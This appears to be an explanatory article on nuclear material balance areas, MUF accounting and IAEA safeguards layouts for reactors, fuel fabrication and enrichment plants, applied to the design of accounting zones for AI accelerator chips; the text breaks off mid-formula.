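# Material balance areas and key measurement points as a design for AI chip accounting zones

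## What a material balance is and why safeguards divide plants into areas

A material balance area is an area, usually a nuclear plant or part of one, for which the operator can determine how much nuclear material crosses the boundary and how much is inside. The operator records everything that enters and leaves, periodically counts or measures the contents, and compares the result with the books. The operator takes measurements at key measurement points, such as the inputs, outputs and stores of a plant, where the material is in a measurable form. These areas are the accounting units of nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that states do not divert civilian uranium and plutonium to weapons.

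Since 2022 several researchers have proposed similar accounts for AI accelerators, the specialized processors that train and run large AI models. Some want to verify international agreements on AI, and others want to enforce export controls. For either purpose, a total is of little use until someone defines the area it covers, a problem the designers of nuclear safeguards faced long ago.

### The balance

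An area's book inventory is what it should hold: the contents at the last count, plus recorded increases, minus recorded decreases. Its physical inventory is what the operator finds at the next count. The gap between them is material unaccounted for, or MUF. The IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, gives the equation as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the beginning physical inventory, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the ending physical inventory. The bracket is the book inventory. A positive MUF means that the operator found less than the books call for, and a negative MUF means more.

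Take a store for fuel assemblies, the bundles of fuel rods that go into a reactor as single units. The numbers are illustrative.

| Entry | Assemblies |
|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 120 |
| Increases (receipts) | 30 |
| Decreases (shipments) | 45 |
| Book inventory | 105 |
| Ending physical inventory | 104 |
| MUF | 1 |

One assembly is unaccounted for. A thief may have taken it, but a clerk may equally have recorded a delivery that never arrived or failed to record a shipment, or the counters may have skipped a rack. The calculation shows only the size of the gap, so finding the cause requires an investigation. The next period starts with the 104 assemblies that the counters found, so later balances don't show an unresolved loss. A separate figure, cumulative MUF, adds up the results of several periods and therefore still includes earlier gaps.

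Counting can also miss a theft. If the thief had left a dummy in the rack, the count would have come to 105 and MUF to zero. The IAEA's procedures for such stores therefore also include checking the identity of items, measuring them without opening them, and verifying that they are intact.

### Items and loose material

The store is an item facility, which keeps all its nuclear material in units that stay whole while they are there. Most reactors are item facilities too. MUF at an item facility should be zero, and any other figure points to a problem that needs investigating, even if it turns out to be a bookkeeping mistake.

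By contrast, bulk facilities such as enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants handle gases, powders and solutions. The operator has to weigh, sample and analyze the material, and every measurement carries some error. Some material also stays behind in pipes and filters, where operators estimate it mostly from models. A non-zero MUF is therefore normal. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) compares money in a bank, which has its value printed on it, with a drum of uranium oxide, whose exact uranium content nobody can determine.

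How far material unaccounted for (MUF) typically falls from zero depends on the process. The IAEA glossary lists the uncertainty to expect when an operator closes a balance, using values from the 1970s. The relative standard deviation is 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.3 percent for uranium fuel fabrication, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, and as much as 25 percent for separate waste stores. If 100,000 kilograms of uranium passed through a fuel fabrication plant, the standard deviation would be 300 kilograms. A MUF of 200 kilograms would then be unremarkable, but theft could also have caused it.

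At a bulk plant, the operator, the state and the IAEA each compare material unaccounted for (MUF) with its estimated uncertainty to test whether it is larger than measurement error can explain. According to the IAEA handbook, MUF is not in itself a sign that anyone has diverted material, but it does estimate how much might have been available for diversion.

### Who keeps the books, who reports and who checks

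The plant operator keeps the records for each material balance area, measures the transfers and takes the physical inventory. A state authority, which should be independent of the operators, sets the accounting rules, checks that operators follow them and sends the reports to the IAEA. The IAEA then uses its own inspectors and measurements to verify the records and reports. The handbook compares the state's checks to a bank's internal audit and the IAEA's to an external audit.

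A bank vault keeps robbers out but offers less protection against employees who have the keys. Sound accounts should reveal a loss no matter who caused it or how, although they can prevent theft only by deterring thieves who expect the loss to be discovered. Accounts matter most where many people handle the material often.

Three reports carry the accounts from the state to the IAEA:

- The inventory change report covers increases and decreases. It is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. The 30 receipts and 45 shipments of the example would go into reports of this kind.
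- The physical inventory listing itemizes what the operator found, batch by batch. A batch is a portion of material that a single set of specifications describes, and it can be one item. Here the listing would cover the 104 assemblies.
- The material balance report sets out the whole calculation, from beginning inventory to MUF. It is due, together with the listing, within 30 days of the physical inventory.

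States do not report movements within an area to the IAEA. They do report certain changes to the material, even if nothing crosses the area's boundary, as when a reactor consumes uranium and produces plutonium.

### Why one balance for a whole country would not do

Suppose that a state drew one boundary, at its borders. Domestic shipments would vanish from the calculation, because each is a decrease at one site and an equal increase at another. As long as sender and receiver record the same quantity, the national figure is simply the sum of the local ones:

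MUF(country) = MUF(site 1) + MUF(site 2) + … + MUF(site n)

The national sum shows how much material is missing but not where it was lost. If the fuel store lost one assembly and everything else balanced, the national MUF would be one, and inspectors would have to search every site in the country. Gaps can also cancel out. If a store were one assembly short and a reactor had one too many, the sum would be zero, and nobody would have a reason to visit either site.

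Measurement error makes this worse. Suppose each assembly holds an illustrative 200 kilograms of uranium. If the store has its own balance, the lost assembly shows up as one missing item when none should be missing. If the store shares a balance with the fuel plant described earlier, the same loss is 200 kilograms against a standard deviation of 300 kilograms, so the plant's measurement errors are enough to hide it.

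A single balance would also be awkward to close, because every site would have to count at the same moment. Otherwise, material that moved between two counts could appear twice or not at all. Separate areas can close their balances on different dates if they record what passes between them.

Local figures are also harder to fake. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, uses missiles as an example. If Russia reports how many it keeps at each base, inspecting one base can prove the report false. If it reports only a national total, a challenger needs to know about many bases to disprove it.

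Most nuclear facilities form a single material balance area. The IAEA handbook allows for two or more in large, complicated facilities such as reprocessing plants, which often need internal controls that one area cannot support. The state and the IAEA agree on the boundaries using criteria in the safeguards agreement, including the accuracy of the material balance.

### The path of an accelerator

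Accelerators also pass through a chain of sites and change form on the way. A fabrication plant, or fab, patterns many copies of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The wafer is then cut into single pieces called dies, some of which do not work. A packaging plant makes an accelerator by joining one or more good dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Server makers mount accelerators on boards and build the boards into servers and racks, which go to data centers, often through distributors. A unit that fails may be sent to a repair depot and come back, or be scrapped. Few companies handle the early stages. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom as the main designers and TSMC and Samsung as manufacturers, and the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the most advanced AI chips at about 90 percent. More companies are involved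 in the later stages. Nvidia sells most of its data-center processors through intermediaries, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. From packaging onward, an accelerator is a countable item, much like a fuel assembly. Counting is harder before that because nobody knows how many dies on a wafer are good until someone tests them.

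### Where the idea of chip accounts came from

In a short forum post, *Tracking Compute Stocks and Flows*, Cullen (2022) asked for historical models for a system in which owners would declare to regulators who holds which numbered chips. Cullen's list of candidates began with fissile material and also included firearms, cars and real estate.

The following April, Baker worked out the nuclear comparison with the aim of verifying AI treaties, such as one requiring an independent auditor to approve the riskiest training runs. An appendix sketches how chip accounts might work. States would tell an international organization the location, specifications and unique identifier of each cutting-edge AI chip, and keep the information current. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask the data center to show them the chips. Baker called the scheme "not a policy suggestion" but offered it as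 evidence that methods already used in arms control could handle most of the verification. The scheme would allow data-center chips only at production sites, data centers, storage sites and destruction sites, or in transit for a limited time, but it does not set up a balance for each.

Baker also listed ways in which the comparison is imperfect. The chip supply chain is far more concentrated than uranium's, which helps, but chips have no obvious equivalent to the particles that enrichment leaves behind, which inspectors can detect some distance away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which likens chip registries to nuclear material accountancy, adds that passive detection at borders does not work for chips because they are not radioactive. If so, safeguards would have to rely more on accounting for chips than they do for nuclear material, because a chip missing from the accounts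 is less likely to be found.

Later treaty proposals have kept some form of accounting. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes custody records along the supply chain and inventory audits at fabs. The regime in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tracks each new chip from fabrication to installation in a controlled facility.

Export controls are a more immediate motive. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that computing power equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 accelerators reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The range is wide because nobody knows what share of the smuggling is detected. *AI Chip Smuggling into China* (IAPS) recommends a chip registry to US policymakers as one response.

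One case in the Epoch AI data superficially resembles a material balance. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 has added to suspicions that processors were diverted to China, but no court has confirmed this. Nvidia said that it had also inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China, but it declined to say whether the hardware in the warehouses accounted for the difference.

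Calling those 50,000 processors MUF would be a mistake. The import figure gives the increases, but a material balance area would also have required a full record of what left the company and a count of the stock at every site and warehouse on one date. The public evidence includes neither, so the gap could be stolen goods, stock in a warehouse or legitimate resales.

A search in December 2026 found no chip regime, in force or proposed, that uses material balance areas, so an accounting zone, the chip counterpart of such an area, is for now a design exercise. The closest match is in Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), which adapts the physical inventory listing into a "Hardware Inventory Report", a confidential list of the chips, memory, networking gear and other equipment in a data center. Krawec rates the report's feasibility as low for now because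 it needs a central body with the power to demand it. The report could also show that equipment is missing only if someone had recorded what entered and left the data center since the previous report.

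## How a boundary is drawn and where the counting happens

Anyone recording what enters and leaves a site must first decide which area the accounts cover. In nuclear safeguards, the operator describes the plant, the IAEA uses the description to choose areas and measurement points, and the state and the IAEA then agree on them in writing. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, sets out these rules and is the model for the safeguards agreements that states without nuclear weapons sign under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

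### From the plant's drawings to an agreed boundary

The procedure starts with the design information questionnaire, a standard form that the state submits for each facility. It covers the plant's purpose, capacity and layout, the form, location and routes of the nuclear material, and the operator's procedures for measuring flows and taking inventory. The IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire* (2013) for conversion and fuel fabrication plants requires a description that includes all process stages, storage areas, and feed, product and waste points. On a similar form for enrichment plants from the ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, operators identify key measurement points, material balance areas and inventory locations. Another ONR form has a separate item for the measurement points and accounting areas that operators use for their own purposes.

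The IAEA therefore rarely designs material balance areas from scratch. According to its 2016 guidance for states, it takes each plant's existing accounting system into account when it establishes them.

When a state reports a new facility also matters, because measurement points are easier to add to a plant's design than to a finished plant. States once had until 180 days before nuclear material arrived to send preliminary information on a new facility. In 1992, the IAEA's Board of Governors approved a change that requires states to send it as soon as they decide to build the facility or authorize its construction.

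IAEA staff then check that the design information is complete and use it to choose the material balance areas, the timing of physical inventories, the records the operator must keep, and the places for seals and cameras. Inspectors may visit the plant to compare it with the drawings. If the state considers some of the information particularly sensitive, the IAEA can study it on the state's premises and leave it there. The state must also tell the IAEA about relevant changes early enough for it to adjust its procedures.

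The examination produces a list of strategic points. Paragraph 116 of INFCIRC/153 defines these as the locations that together give the IAEA the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards under normal conditions. People measure material at some of these points, while others may have only a camera or a seal.

The list also limits access. On routine inspections, the IAEA's inspectors have access only to the agreed strategic points and to the accounting and operating records. Until the list exists, inspectors checking a state's initial report may go wherever the report or their own inspections indicate nuclear material. Afterwards, the IAEA must consult the state about a special inspection to go further, although states with an additional protocol grant wider access. A location that everyone overlooked during the examination may therefore be hard to reach once a dispute has begun.

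Key measurement points are the strategic points that provide the measurements for the material balance. Paragraph 108 includes inputs, outputs, stores and the points where the operator measures material before discarding it. A scale at the exit of a store could be a flow point, and the store itself an inventory point. The reports give the flow point for each inventory change, and the physical inventory listing shows each batch under its inventory point.

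Operators do not have to remeasure everything at each point. In the IAEA's reporting codes, one letter means that the operator measured the batch in the material balance area, and another means that it was measured elsewhere. Two more codes mean that the operator is repeating a figure from an earlier report. An inspector can therefore tell a new measurement from a figure that has been reported for the same drum for years.

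The last step is to record all this in the safeguards agreement's subsidiary arrangements, which consist of a general part for the whole state and an attachment for each facility. According to the IAEA handbook, the facility attachment specifies the flow and inventory points, the typical batches and, normally, the timing of the physical inventory. The IAEA has model attachments for various types of plant, which serve as a basis for negotiation. The state and the IAEA can change the arrangements without amending the agreement itself, so they can redraw a boundary when a plant changes.

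### The two conditions

Under paragraph 110, a material balance area may lie inside or outside a facility, but it has to meet two conditions:

- The operator can determine the quantity of nuclear material in each transfer into or out of the area.
- The operator can determine the physical inventory of the area when necessary, using specified procedures.

An area whose boundary fell halfway along a pipe with no meter or sampling point would fail the first condition, because nobody would know how much material had crossed it. The boundary would have to move to a place such as a tank, where staff could measure the volume and take samples. An area would fail the second condition if it contained a vessel whose contents nobody could measure or estimate at inventory time.

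The second condition requires the operator to determine the inventory only when necessary, because the book inventory covers the time between counts. The operator may also use estimates derived from measurements, so material that sticks to pipes and filters can be included in the accounts.

Neither condition depends on the material being uranium or plutonium. A warehouse of boxed accelerators could meet both if staff scanned every box at the only door and could count the boxes on the shelves. The door and the shelves would then serve as its key measurement points. If the warehouse had a second door without a scanner, it would fail the first condition, because boxes could enter or leave unrecorded.

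### The size of an area

Many possible boundaries would meet both conditions. The IAEA chooses among them using four criteria in paragraph 46(b). The first is that an area's size should be related to the accuracy of its material balance. The reason is that, under the model agreement, the technical conclusion of the IAEA's verification is a statement for each area of the amount of material unaccounted for (MUF), with limits of accuracy. If those limits are wide, the statement offers little assurance.

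"Wide" here means wide relative to the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. That amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, 75 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates.

The table gives the IAEA glossary's expected uncertainties for all seven types of bulk plant, and the last column applies them to 1,000 kilograms of material.

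| Type of plant | Relative standard deviation | Standard deviation per 1,000 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.002 | 2 kg |
| Uranium fabrication | 0.003 | 3 kg |
| Plutonium fabrication | 0.005 | 5 kg |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.008 | 8 kg |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 0.010 | 10 kg |
| Separate scrap storage | 0.04 | 40 kg |
| Separate waste storage | 0.25 | 250 kg |

If a reprocessing plant separated 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the standard deviation of its annual balance would be 0.010 × 8,000 = 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

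A loss would have to be much larger than that to stand out reliably. Suppose inspectors investigate whenever MUF exceeds 1.645 standard deviations, here about 132 kilograms. Measurement error alone would then trigger an investigation in 5 percent of years. To have a 95 percent chance of triggering one, a loss would have to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations, for a total of about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities.

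A uranium fuel plant is in a better position even if it handles far more material. If it handled 1,000 tonnes a year, for example, the standard deviation would be 3 tonnes of uranium. At 4 percent enrichment, and with the same relative uncertainty for uranium-235, this would be 120 kilograms of uranium-235, or 1.6 significant quantities.

At the reprocessing plant, the standard deviation would fall to one significant quantity only if each area handled no more than 800 kilograms of plutonium a year. The operator would need ten parallel lines, each with its own balance. Dividing the process into ten consecutive steps would not work, because the same 8 tonnes would flow through every step.

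Another option is to close the balance more often. In near-real-time accountancy, which the glossary describes as suited to bulk areas with large throughput, the operator continuously updates detailed data on contents and flows. With monthly balances, each would cover about 667 kilograms, and at 1 percent the standard deviation would be below 7 kilograms. That figure is optimistic because the errors in measuring the plant's contents do not shrink when the period is shorter. A scale that always reads slightly high would also add an error in the same direction every month.

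### Walls, seals and cameras

Accurate instruments do little for a material balance if material can leave through an opening where nobody measures it. The second criterion is therefore to use containment and surveillance (seals, barriers and cameras) to help ensure that all flows are measured. The operator and the IAEA can then concentrate on measuring at a few points.

This favors boundaries that follow existing walls. The IAEA's model agreement names containment as one means of defining the areas, to keep the system cost-effective. If the containment changes unexpectedly in a way that could have let someone remove material, the state must send the IAEA a special report without delay.

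Seals can also save work during an inventory. Some reactors run for about 18 months between refuelings, and inspectors cannot check the fuel in a closed core. If the core has been under seal since the last inventory, the IAEA can verify the rest of the material and check the core when it is next opened. But a broken seal shows only that someone may have had access, not how much material is missing. INFCIRC/153 therefore treats accountancy as the fundamental measure and containment and surveillance as complementary ones.

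### Merged areas and small holders

Operators may divide their plants more finely than the IAEA needs. Under the third criterion, the IAEA may combine several areas, even at different sites, into one for its own accounts when it determines that this is consistent with its verification requirements.

A state can also subdivide an IAEA area for its own purposes. The IAEA handbook explains how to keep the two sets of accounts compatible. All the agreed flow and inventory points stay as they are, each inventory point falls within one of the smaller areas, and the state adds flow points on the new internal boundaries. The state can then combine the smaller areas' accounts to get the IAEA's figures.

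Merging is especially useful for hospitals, universities and factories that hold a little nuclear material. A site counts as a location outside facilities if it customarily uses no more than one effective kilogram, a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram. Enriched uranium is counted as its weight in kilograms times the square of its enrichment, so 100 kilograms at 4 percent enrichment is 0.16 effective kilograms.

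A catch-all material balance area covers many such locations in a state, often with each location as a key measurement point. The state then reports one balance instead of dozens. If an area outside facilities has a content and annual throughput of no more than five effective kilograms each, the IAEA may make at most one routine inspection a year.

Losses are harder to trace in a catch-all area. If a hospital sends a container to a university in the same area, nothing crosses the boundary, so the general rules do not require a report to the IAEA. The next physical inventory will list the container under the university. If it is missing from both sites, the balance will show a gap, but inspectors will need the holders' or the state's records to find out who had it last. A catch-all accounting zone for laboratories and small companies with a few accelerators each would have the same weakness.

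### Sensitive process steps

The fourth criterion protects trade secrets. At a state's request, the IAEA may establish a special area around a process step that involves commercially sensitive information. Inspectors can then concentrate on what enters and leaves the step, and the operator does not have to explain everything that happens in between.

Such an area must still meet the two conditions of paragraph 110, including a physical inventory when necessary. To keep the process secret during an inventory, the operator could run it until it is empty and move all the material to a store that inspectors can enter. Where that is impractical, the operator would have to agree with the IAEA on another way to establish the contents. Chipmakers would probably ask for similar protection, for instance to keep competitors from learning what share of their dies work.

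### What an internal boundary costs

Dividing a plant helps to locate a loss, but it also creates a flow that someone must measure. The effect on accuracy follows from the balance equation. Suppose that material X enters stage A of a plant, F passes from A to B, and Y leaves B. Let S be the beginning physical inventory of a stage minus its ending physical inventory. Then

MUF(A) = S(A) + X − F

MUF(B) = S(B) + F − Y

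MUF(plant) = S(A) + S(B) + X − Y

When the first two lines are added, F cancels, provided that both stages book the same figure for it. If the measurement errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

Var(A) = Var(S(A)) + Var(X) + Var(F)

Var(B) = Var(S(B)) + Var(F) + Var(Y)

Var(plant) = Var(S(A)) + Var(S(B)) + Var(X) + Var(Y)

Stage A's balance is therefore more accurate than the whole plant's only if Var(F) is smaller than Var(S(B)) + Var(Y), meaning that the new measurement has less variance than the total for the measurements it removes from the calculation.

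In this example, the standard deviation is 30 kilograms for X and for Y, and 10 kilograms for S in each stage. The table compares an internal flow that the operator measures well (a standard deviation of 20 kilograms) with one measured badly (60 kilograms).

| Balance | Standard deviation, F measured well | Standard deviation, F measured badly |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plant | 45 kg | 45 kg |
| Stage A | 37 kg | 68 kg |
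| Stage B | 37 kg | 68 kg |

Suppose 100 kilograms disappear from stage A. In the plant's balance, the loss is 2.2 standard deviations. In stage A's own balance, it is 2.7 standard deviations if the internal measurement is good, and inspectors also know where to look, but only 1.5 if the measurement is bad, which measurement error could easily explain.

Even then, the operator can add the balances of A and B to recover the balance of the whole plant. The sum also makes it easier to detect a loss split between the two stages. If a thief took 50 kilograms from each stage, the loss would be only 1.3 standard deviations in either balance, even with the good measurement, but 2.2 in the sum. It therefore makes sense to test both the separate areas and the total.

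An error in F creates equal and opposite gaps in A and B. If the operator overstates the flow by 50 kilograms, A appears to have gained 50 kilograms and B to have lost 50. Gaps like these are a reason to check the instrument between the stages before investigating possible theft.

More areas also mean more false alarms. If each balance has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, ten areas have a 40 percent chance of at least one per period. Each alarm takes up the operator's and the inspectors' time, and the extra instruments cost money.

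Internal boundaries work best where measurement is easy. For a fuel fabrication plant, the IAEA handbook suggests separate areas for the feed store, the process and the product store. This keeps the large stocks out of the process balance, which makes that balance more sensitive. It also separates material unaccounted for (MUF) in the process from shipper/receiver differences, the gaps between what a sender reports and what the receiver measures.

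A correct count of intact, identifiable items has no measurement error, so Var(F) is zero and an extra boundary does not reduce accuracy. Scanning and record-keeping would still cost money, and clerks would still make mistakes. Accounting zones for finished accelerators could therefore be quite small wherever reliable scans are cheap. Before packaging, nobody may yet know how many dies work, so it would matter much more to put the boundary just after a test.

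### What the state has to report

The state must also report an inventory change whenever material crosses the boundary, giving the identity and quantity of each batch, the date, and the areas that sent and received it. The receiving area first records the sender's figure. If it then measures 95 kilograms in a drum that should hold 100, it reports a shipper/receiver difference of 5 kilograms as a separate entry. The IAEA compares the shipments reported for one area with the receipts reported for the other and sends states the results twice a year.

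An operator who moves a drum between two rooms in the same material balance area must still record where it is, although the state does not report the move. A new boundary between the rooms would turn the move into a shipment and a receipt. Inspectors can check some movements within an area at strategic points, such as the transfer of fuel into and out of a reactor core.

Some changes do go into the reports although the material stays where it is:

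| Change inside the area | What the state reports |
|---|---|
| A reactor consumes uranium and produces plutonium | A loss of uranium and a production of plutonium |
| Blending moves uranium from one category to another, such as from enriched to natural | A decrease in the first category and an increase in the second |
| The operator renames a batch or moves its contents into another batch | A decrease in the old batch and an equal increase in the new one |
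| The operator stores waste from which nobody can recover the material for now | A transfer to retained waste, which stays under safeguards but leaves the area's inventory |
| An accident destroys material beyond recovery | An accidental loss |

Exemptions from safeguards and the termination of safeguards also produce entries of this kind.

Changes of category have a close parallel in chipmaking. When a packaging plant turns dies into accelerators, nothing crosses its boundary, yet the number of dies falls and the number of accelerators rises. If each accelerator contains two dies, making 100 accelerators uses 200 dies. The accounts would need a conversion entry that records both changes. Without it, the plant would appear to have lost 200 dies and gained 100 accelerators with no recorded source.

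## How reactors, fuel plants, enrichment plants and reprocessing plants are divided

The rules for drawing material balance areas allow very different layouts. A power reactor can be a single area, while a reprocessing plant may need four or more. The IAEA's design guides describe typical layouts for the main types of nuclear plant, but they have no legal force, and the agreed layout of a real plant may differ.

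### A power reactor

Fuel for a light water reactor, the most common type, arrives and leaves as whole assemblies. The IAEA's reactor guide shows the plant as one material balance area with three inventory points and four flow points.

| Point | Type | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt of fresh fuel | Flow | Inspectors remove the seal from the transport container, then identify and count the assemblies as the operator unloads them |
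| Fresh fuel store | Inventory | Inspectors count the assemblies, read their identifiers and measure a sample of them |
| Transfer to the core | Flow | Cameras record the fuel movements |
| Core | Inventory | Inspectors count the assemblies during refueling and seal the core afterwards |
| Transfer to the spent fuel pond | Flow | Cameras cover the transfer canal, and a seal on its gate shows whether anyone has opened it |
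| Spent fuel pond | Inventory | Inspectors count the assemblies and check that they are really spent fuel |
| Shipment of spent fuel | Flow | Inspectors identify and measure the assemblies, then seal the transport cask |

Only the receipt and shipment points lie on the boundary of a reactor's material balance area. The other key measurement points are used to track fuel inside it. A boundary between the core and the spent fuel pond would mean recording shipments and receipts at every refueling without making the count more exact.

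Inspectors usually seal the core at the concrete slab or shield above the reactor vessel instead of on the vessel itself. Before the operator opens the core, inspectors may install a second camera in case the first one fails. If both failed, they would have to verify the fuel again.

In the pond, spent fuel gives off a faint blue light called Cerenkov glow. An inspector stands on a bridge directly above each assembly and looks for the glow through a special viewer, since a steel dummy would not produce it. The method works only if the water is clear and still and nothing blocks the view from above, so the IAEA prefers racks with a single layer of fuel.

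None of these checks shows how much plutonium the fuel contains. The composition of used fuel is hard to calculate accurately and even harder to measure. The records therefore combine an exact count of assemblies with a calculated amount of plutonium, and any error in the calculation goes undetected until someone dissolves the fuel.

A count is also less useful if people can open the items. At some reactors, staff can take an assembly apart to replace a defective fuel rod, so someone could remove a rod without changing the number of assemblies. An operator could also borrow assemblies from another site to fill a gap during an inspection, which is one reason for the IAEA to inspect several sites at the same time.

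Other reactors have smaller items that move more often. Some types refuel while they are running, and automatic counters record each bundle of fuel that leaves the core. In a pebble bed reactor, whose fuel comes in balls, a monitor would have to distinguish fresh, spent and damaged balls from plain graphite ones. Some small reactors may have fuel elements so short that operators stack them in storage. One solution is to pack the elements in baskets and seal each basket before stacking it, so inspectors can check one seal instead of many elements.

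### A fuel fabrication plant

A fuel fabrication plant turns loose material into countable items. In a typical plant, uranium hexafluoride arrives in steel cylinders. The operator heats it into a gas, converts it to uranium oxide powder, presses the powder into pellets and bakes them in a furnace. Machines grind the pellets to size, and workers load them into rods and assemble the rods into bundles.

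Some plants have three material balance areas: a receiving area, a process area and a product store. Material stays in closed containers or finished assemblies in the receiving area and the product store, so staff can count it there. The IAEA's fuel fabrication guide numbers six flow points:

| Flow point | What crosses it |
|---|---|
| 1 | Feed material entering the plant, or leaving it again if necessary |
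| 2 | Feed moving from the receiving area to the process area |
| 3 | Finished fuel moving from the process area to the product store |
| 4 | Products leaving the plant, usually as fuel assemblies |
| 5 | High-grade nuclear material entering or leaving, if the plant handles any |
| 6 | Solid waste and laboratory samples |

The inventory points are generally in the stores, and the process area needs at least one for the material still in the equipment.

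At the receiving area, inspectors count the containers, weigh some of them and take samples. In the process area, staff need to know the weight or volume of the material, how much of it is uranium, and how much of the uranium is uranium-235. For a finished assembly, inspectors can place a ring of neutron detectors around the fuel and use another probe to find the length that contains uranium. Combining the two measurements gives the total uranium-235 without opening the assembly.

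Hold-up, the material that sticks to the inside of equipment, is the hardest quantity to determine. Every stage also produces scrap and waste, including dust from grinding the pellets, and the plant recycles some of it. If the plant switches between enrichments, leftovers from one production run may mix with the next. The following balance for a process area uses illustrative numbers.

| Entry | Uranium |
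|---|---|
| Beginning physical inventory | 2,000 kg |
| Received from the receiving area | 50,000 kg |
| Sent to the product store | 48,200 kg |
| Sent out as waste and samples | 300 kg |
| Book inventory | 3,500 kg |
| Ending physical inventory, including 60 kg of estimated hold-up | 3,420 kg |
| MUF | 80 kg |

At the 0.3 percent uncertainty typical of uranium fuel fabrication, the standard deviation would be 150 kilograms, so 80 kilograms of material unaccounted for (MUF) is unremarkable. If staff had forgotten to count the hold-up, MUF would have been 140 kilograms.

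The operator could hide a theft by overstating this uncertainty. If a theft raised MUF to 400 kilograms, the gap would be 2.7 standard deviations. If the operator claimed its measurements were half as accurate as they really were, the same gap would be 1.3 standard deviations and might pass as measurement error. Inspectors therefore check the claimed uncertainties as well as the measurements. They also work out what losses are reasonable for the process and verify scrap when it reaches the recovery plant. A chipmaker could hide working dies in a similar way by overstating how many had failed.

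A single area for the whole plant can also separate shipper/receiver differences from MUF in the process if it has enough measurement points.

Inspectors do not need to be present for every delivery. The operator normally reports receipts and shipments on the same day and keeps new material unused for an agreed time. Inspectors can then arrive at short notice and choose any of it to check. The plant needs enough storage space to keep the waiting material apart from the rest.

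### A centrifuge enrichment plant

An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7 percent in natural uranium to a few percent for reactor fuel. Cylinders of uranium hexafluoride go to feed stations, where the operator heats them and pipes the gas into cascades, groups of connected centrifuges. At withdrawal stations, other cylinders collect the enriched product and the leftover uranium, called tails.

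The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* describes four possible material balance areas:

- receipt and shipment, including cylinder storage
- material in the process
- weighing, sampling and analysis
- waste and other material

The most important division is between cylinder storage and the process. A simplified layout with only these two areas could have the following measurement points.

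| Area | Inventory points | Flow points |
|---|---|---|
| Cylinder storage | Feed, product and tails cylinders | Cylinders arriving at and leaving the plant; cylinders moving to and from the process |
| Process | Cylinders at the feed and withdrawal stations; gas and deposits in the equipment | The same cylinder movements to and from storage; samples and waste leaving the process |

A boundary here separates shipping problems from process problems. A difference between a new cylinder's weight and the higher weight the sender reported appears in the storage area, while a loss of uranium between the feed and withdrawal stations appears as MUF in the process area. Cylinders also suit transfers across the boundary because staff can identify, weigh and seal them.

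The amount of uranium-235 in a cylinder is

uranium-235 = (gross weight − empty weight) × uranium share × enrichment

For an illustrative cylinder that weighs 14,400 kilograms full and 2,400 kilograms empty, natural uranium hexafluoride gives

12,000 kg × 0.676 × 0.00711 = 57.7 kg of uranium-235

*Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) gives the normal accuracy of an operator's scale as about 0.01 percent of the total weight. For the full cylinder, that would be 1.4 kilograms, equivalent to about 7 grams of uranium-235. A 1 percent error in the enrichment measurement would change the uranium-235 figure far more, by almost 600 grams.

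The IAEA's portable scales are accurate only to within 1 to 5 percent, so inspectors prefer to use the operator's scale and test it with sealed check weights. They estimate enrichment from the gamma radiation that comes through the cylinder's steel wall. The reading depends on the wall's thickness, so they measure that with ultrasound. For more accurate results, they send samples to a laboratory.

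Some uranium remains in a cylinder after the operator empties it, so an "empty" cylinder still belongs in the accounts. Its official empty weight may change when the owner has it recertified.

Staff cannot weigh the gas inside running centrifuges, and stopping the plant for an inventory would be uneconomic. However, far more uranium flows through the process in a year than is inside it at any time, so inspectors concentrate on the cylinders that enter and leave. During the annual inventory, the operator can replace the cylinders at the stations with ones that inspectors have already checked, so that inspectors can then check those that were in use.

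The accounts need separate balances for total uranium and uranium-235 because an operator could replace a cylinder of enriched uranium with one containing the same weight of natural uranium. The total uranium balance would not change, but if the original uranium was enriched to 4 percent, about four-fifths of its uranium-235 would be missing.

### The Hexapartite compromise

Inspectors also need to know what happens between the feed and withdrawal stations, but companies do not want competitors to learn how their centrifuges work, and governments do not want the technology to help anyone build a secret enrichment plant. In the early 1980s, the Hexapartite Safeguards Project brought together the inspectorates and countries with centrifuge programs. It produced a model approach that tries to give inspectors the information they need while protecting the technology.

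The operator makes all receipts and shipments available for verification, and inspectors verify a random selection of at least 20 percent of the flow. Inspectors also get limited-frequency unannounced access to the cascade halls. The cylinder checks cover the declared material, and the visits are meant to show whether anyone has changed the plant or is using it for something else.

Random selection makes a large falsification risky even if inspectors check only a fifth of the cylinders. If an operator falsified r cylinders out of a large number, and inspectors always recognized a false one when they checked it, the chance of detection would be about

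1 − 0.8^r

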